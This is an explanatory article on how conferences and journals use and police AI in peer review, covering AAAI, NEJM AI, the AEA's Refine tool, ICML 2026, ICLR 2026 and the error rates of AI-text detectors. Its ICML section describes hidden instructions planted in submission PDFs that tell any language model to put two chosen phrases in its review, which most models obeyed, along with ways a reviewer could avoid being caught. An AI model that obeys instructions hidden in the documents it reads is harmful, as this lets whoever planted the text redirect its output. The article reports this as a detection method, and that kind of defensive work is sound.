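AAAI's official AI reviews for its 2026 conference contained no scores, and people still wrote the other reviews. *NEJM AI*, a journal about AI in medicine, gives models a larger role. In an editorial on 26 November 2025, it described a fast track that produces decisions on selected papers within seven days, according to the peer-review newsletter Scalene (2025). The editors weigh opinions from an associate editor, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 (Zimmer and Bousquet, 2026, *The Challenges of Scientific Publishing*). The journal published its prompts and the models' responses. Both models are now well behind the best available, but replacing them would take some care, because Guo found that two versions of one company's model can disagree about most of the papers they review.

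The American Economic Association (AEA) uses AI late in the review process. Rousseau (2026), in *Annual Elections and Other Announcements*, told members on 14 August that AEA journals would run a tool called Refine on papers that have received, or are under serious consideration for, an invitation to revise and resubmit. The tool only looks for technical mistakes. Editors will not use it to judge a paper's importance or to screen submissions in bulk. Authors get the comments and only have to address the ones they find useful, so a false alarm does them little harm. Refine announced the same month that the Econometric Society also uses the tool, according to Society Speaks' *Solve for the (Refine) equilibrium* (2026).

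Authors in the AEA's pilot were overwhelmingly in favour. It is less clear that Refine was the right tool, since GPT-5.5 caught more errors in Litvak's test for a tiny fraction of the price. The AEA may be paying partly for the guarantee that nobody keeps the manuscripts or trains on them.

### Confidentiality, accountability and competence

Hoch lists four risks that restrictions on reviewers' use of AI are meant to reduce: leaks of unpublished work, less rigorous assessment, reviewers passing off AI output as their own, and easier manipulation of reviewing by paper mills. Restrictions do little against paper mills, which already break the rules. The other three risks concern confidentiality, competence and accountability.

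Confidentiality is a good reason to keep manuscripts out of public chatbots, but it is the easiest problem to solve. A model that runs on the reviewer's own computer doesn't send the manuscript to anyone, and a university can sign a contract that limits what a company does with uploads. So confidentiality alone justifies Elsevier's ban on giving a manuscript to a private tool only if reviewers can't be trusted to tell which tools are private, which is a fair concern. ICML counts even a consumer subscription as safe if the reviewer has opted out of training, and admits that its definition is an oversimplification.

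A reviewer who lets a model form the judgement may be unable to defend it when the authors reply, even if the model is local and secure. Nearly every policy therefore makes reviewers responsible for the whole content of their reviews. That responsibility is harder to enforce because most reviewers are anonymous. *AI and the Future of Academic Peer Review*, by Porsdam Mann, Aboy and colleagues, reports that reviewers signed only 5.6% of reviews at one ecology journal where signing is optional. A journal can stop inviting a careless reviewer, but an overworked reviewer might welcome that. Conferences can impose a stronger penalty, since many of their reviewers have their own papers under review at the same time.

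The competence argument has weakened as models have improved. Porsdam Mann and colleagues argue that AI should be compared with human reviewing as it really is, and cite a 1998 experiment in which reviewers found on average two of eight weaknesses planted in a manuscript. About one in six found none. Current models do better in most tests with planted errors, so a complete ban probably lets through some errors that a model would have caught.

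The argument is stronger for questions of taste and importance. Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026), in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, sorted ten common reviewing criteria by whether a reliable right answer exists when the reviewers decide. Only completeness of reporting clearly has one. Novelty, significance, clarity and fit with the venue have none, and the other five, including technical soundness, are in between. Nobody can show that either a model or a human reviewer judges significance correctly. This favours rules that vary by task, such as the AAS policy, which lets a model check code but not replace reading the paper.

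None of these reasons addresses convergence among reviews. Three competent reviewers who use secure models and take full responsibility for their reviews can still raise the same points because they asked the same model.

### How ICML enforced its ban

ICML 2026 hid instructions in the PDF of every submission, in text that a human reader would not see. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), who ran the conference, describe the method in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*. They compiled a dictionary of 170,000 phrases and drew two at random for each paper. The hidden text told any language model that read the PDF to include both phrases in its review. In tests shortly before the submission deadline, most models complied more than 80% of the time.

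The organisers could calculate the false positive rate because they had drawn the phrases at random. The dictionary contains

$$\frac{170{,}000 \times 169{,}999}{2} \approx 14 \text{ billion}$$

possible pairs. Suppose that a reviewer working alone happens to use eight phrases from the dictionary. Those eight make 28 pairs, so the chance that one of them is the paper's pair is about 1 in 500 million. Over the roughly 50,000 reviews written under the ban, the chance of even one false match would be about 1 in 10,000. ICML's own calculation gave the same figure, 0.0001. Unlike a detector's errors, a false match doesn't depend on whether someone writes like a model. A person read every flagged review as well, in case the reviewer had merely mentioned finding the hidden text.

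The check flagged 795 reviews by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use a model. ICML deleted these reviews and removed 51 of the reviewers because more than half of their reviews were flagged. Among the 506 reviewers, 398 were reviewing in return for having their own papers considered. ICML rejected those papers, 497 in all, or about 2% of all submissions. Some of the reviewers wrote to accept responsibility.

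About 1.5% of the reviews written under the ban were flagged, while 22.5% of the surveyed reviewers working under it admitted using a model. The method can only catch someone who gives the PDF to a model, gets a reply that follows the hidden instruction, and copies the reply with both phrases intact. It misses reviewers who ask a model to explain a theorem, because any phrases appear in the chat and not in the review, and reviewers who paste in only their own draft for polishing, because the model never receives the PDF. These were the two uses reviewers reported most often, and the ban covered both. Reviewers could also have looked for the hidden text, since the method was public for almost the whole reviewing period. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that it may catch only the most careless cases.

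The penalty was therefore harsh but uneven. Reviewers who pasted in a model's criticisms had their papers rejected, which also penalised any co-authors, while those who reworded the criticisms were not caught. In ICML's defence, it assigned the ban on using models only to people who had chosen it or said they would accept either policy. It took no action under the permissive policy, where a match would have been weaker evidence because a reviewer could legitimately upload the PDF and then have the model polish a review in the same conversation.

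The method may also stop working. Attackers hide instructions in documents too, so developers have good reason to train models to ignore them, and a model that ignores all hidden instructions will ignore ICML's.

### ICLR 2026 and its area chairs

On 19 November 2025, after complaints about AI-written papers and reviews, ICLR announced that it would use detectors only to decide which cases its area chairs should look at. It would act only if a chair found concrete evidence, such as false claims or references to papers that do not exist. It would reject papers whose authors had used a model extensively without disclosing it. Reviewers who posted very poor reviews would face consequences, including rejection of their own papers.

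In its later account, ICLR says that it ran two detectors on all its reviews and emailed area chairs about reviews that both classed as entirely AI-written. The chairs were to treat this as one sign of low quality, as they would an extremely short review. ICLR did not want to punish reviewers who made sound judgements but used a model to help with the writing. It will drop reviewers whom chairs repeatedly flagged for poor reviews. The account mentions no rejections of reviewers' own papers and gives no count of flagged reviews, so it is impossible to tell how much the November announcement changed.

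Someone also exploited a flaw in the reviewing website and released the names of many authors, reviewers and area chairs. Reports of threats, harassment and attempted collusion followed. ICLR reset all scores to their pre-discussion values and assigned new area chairs, who had to work out how the discussion would have ended.

ICLR was stricter about invented references, which are easier to prove. Software extracted the references from each paper and looked them up in databases and on the web. It wrongly flagged many references, for example when authors had translated a foreign title into English. An area chair and then the program chairs checked each flag, so at least three people looked at every flagged paper. ICLR rejected every paper with a confirmed fake and let authors appeal. ICLR says this is partly why it rejected an unusually high number of submissions without review, 779 of 19,525.

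### Why detectors cannot enforce a polishing rule

Enforcing a rule that lets reviewers polish their reviews with a language model, but not have it write them, requires telling a polished human review from one that a model wrote. Saha and colleagues tested whether detectors can do this in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*. They started with 3,499 conference reviews from 2017 or earlier, before capable language models were available. They had models polish some of the reviews, expand others from a few key points, and write new reviews from the papers alone. The table shows how often the two commercial detectors classed a text as "AI" rather than "mixed" or "human" in the harder part of the test, which used several models and prompts.

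| Text | Pangram | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Human review | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| Human review that a model polished | 3.1% | 3.4% |
| Review that a model expanded from a person's key points | 92.6% | 89.4% |
| Review that a model wrote from the paper and the guidelines | 97.0% | 96.0% |

Both detectors are good at spotting reviews that models wrote, but enforcing a rule that allows polishing depends on how often they wrongly flag polished reviews (second row). NeurIPS 2025 had more than 75,000 reviews. If reviewers had polished all of them, as a polishing-only policy allows, a 3% error rate would have meant about 2,250 false accusations. Pangram's error rate ranged from 0.5% for reviews polished with GPT-5 to 5.5% for those polished with a Qwen model, so a reviewer's risk of a false accusation would depend partly on which model they used.

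Requiring both detectors to agree, as ICLR did with Pangram and GPTZero, should reduce mistakes. If the two made their mistakes independently, both would misjudge about 0.1% of polished reviews, or roughly 80 in 75,000. Their mistakes are probably not independent, since some human writing looks more like a model's, so the true number would be higher. That may be tolerable for a warning to an area chair, but Saha and colleagues want a rate far below 0.1% for a charge of misconduct.

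Reviewers can also accidentally break a rule that allows models only for polishing. Models sometimes added new criticisms when asked only to polish a review, especially if the prompt included the paper, did not tell the model to preserve the content, or set a generous word limit. Pangram classed around 20% of reviews polished with such careless prompts as AI-written.

A ban is easier to enforce with detectors in one respect, because a "mixed" result would also count as a breach. When Saha and colleagues ran AI-written reviews through a commercial tool that disguises AI text, the detector Pangram still classed 92.8% of them as AI or mixed. But it classed 74.7% of human reviews polished with AI as human, so most reviewers who broke a ban by polishing would go unnoticed. GPTZero missed only 10.5% of the polished reviews, though it wrongly flagged 1% of purely human ones. These percentages come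 from simulated reviews and will change as the makers update the detectors.

A detector has more text to judge in a whole paper than in a short passage. The NeurIPS 2026 position paper track rejected 178 submissions, 18.4% of the total, because Pangram flagged a large share of their text. Saha and colleagues say that their 3% error rate applies to short passages and does not undermine these rejections. If errors in different passages were independent, a paper that a model had only polished would almost never have half its passages flagged. But the errors may not be independent, because one author's style runs through the whole paper.

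### What should come next

Baumann and colleagues argue that AI systems should not write reviews until venues have tested them, and they set three requirements. A system must withstand attempts to manipulate it, including simple rewording of a paper. Its error reports must be accurate enough to show to reviewers; Baumann and colleagues cite false positive rates of up to 35% in existing tools. The venue must also publish its prompts, model versions and how it uses the output. They accept AI for work that a person can check quickly, such as finding invented references. Their proposal limits what conferences deploy, so it does not depend on detecting what reviewers do in private. They cite the ICLR 2025 trial of AI feedback and two 2026 experiments as examples of good practice. At NeurIPS, area chairs will rate reviews without knowing whether the reviewer worked alone or with a model. At EMNLP,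 the AI reviews play no part in decisions.

Human reviewing would fail some of these tests too, but many reviewers are also cautious about AI reviews. Baumann and colleagues cite a survey in which 56% of ICLR 2025 reviewers did not support official AI reviews.

Biswas and colleagues, who ran the AAAI pilot, think their system is already good enough to supplement human reviews. Respondents to their survey valued an impartial review as protection against inconsistent reviewers and some kinds of misconduct. The ICLR breach makes that benefit more concrete, because a model can't be threatened into raising a score. Kim and colleagues also conclude that AI reviewers could complement human ones but should not replace them. This position differs from that of Baumann and colleagues mainly on timing. AAAI's AI reviews had no scores for authors to inflate, which weakens one objection to using them now,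 but the reviews' criticisms still reached the people making decisions.

Others expect AI to do most of the reviewing. Isaac Kohane, the editor of *NEJM AI*, predicts that it will write better reviews than a large majority of current reviewers and transform publishing within the decade (Kohane, in *A Singular Disruption of Scientific Publishing*). A shortage of reviewers adds to the pressure to use AI. Zimmer and Bousquet, the current and former editors of a pharmacology journal, say that journals often approach 30 or 40 people to find two reviewers. They too expect AI to replace reviewers eventually, but they see this as a threat to trust in science and doubt that models can recognise a real advance.

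The best evidence for relying mainly on AI is King and Worthington's finding that Claude's reviews beat those of paid experts almost every time. But they compared single reviews, and a journal that relied only on models would get several reviews that miss many of the same things.

Wang and colleagues, writing in October 2026, would leave the choice between people and models open and limit how much any single reviewer can influence a decision. Under their proposal, whoever writes a criticism does not also turn it into a score, and someone else checks an important judgement before it counts. Authors can challenge judgements, and the record shows which influential ones turned out to be unsupported. In one version of this, two separate tracks report to the area chair:

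- An AI reviewer writes a critique without a score. People then record where they agree or disagree with it and what it left out, before they form their own judgement.
- A person writes a critique. A model gives the score that best fits it, and checks whether the evidence supports the criticisms and whether they are serious enough to affect the decision.

They tried this on one borderline paper with ChatGPT-5.1, four human supervisors and an area chair. All four supervisors found checking the AI critique easier than writing a review, but only two looked at the paper. The chair found the final decision neither easier nor harder. Someone who reads only the critique can't notice that the model has overlooked an equation or misquoted a sentence, and AI reviews of Nature-family papers repeatedly made both mistakes.

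Letting a model set the score could also penalise papers that happen to get a thorough reviewer. In Guo's test, critiques that listed more weaknesses led to lower ratings whichever model did the rating. A reviewer who lists 20 small problems can still recommend acceptance, but a model scoring from the critique would have to recognise that the problems are small.
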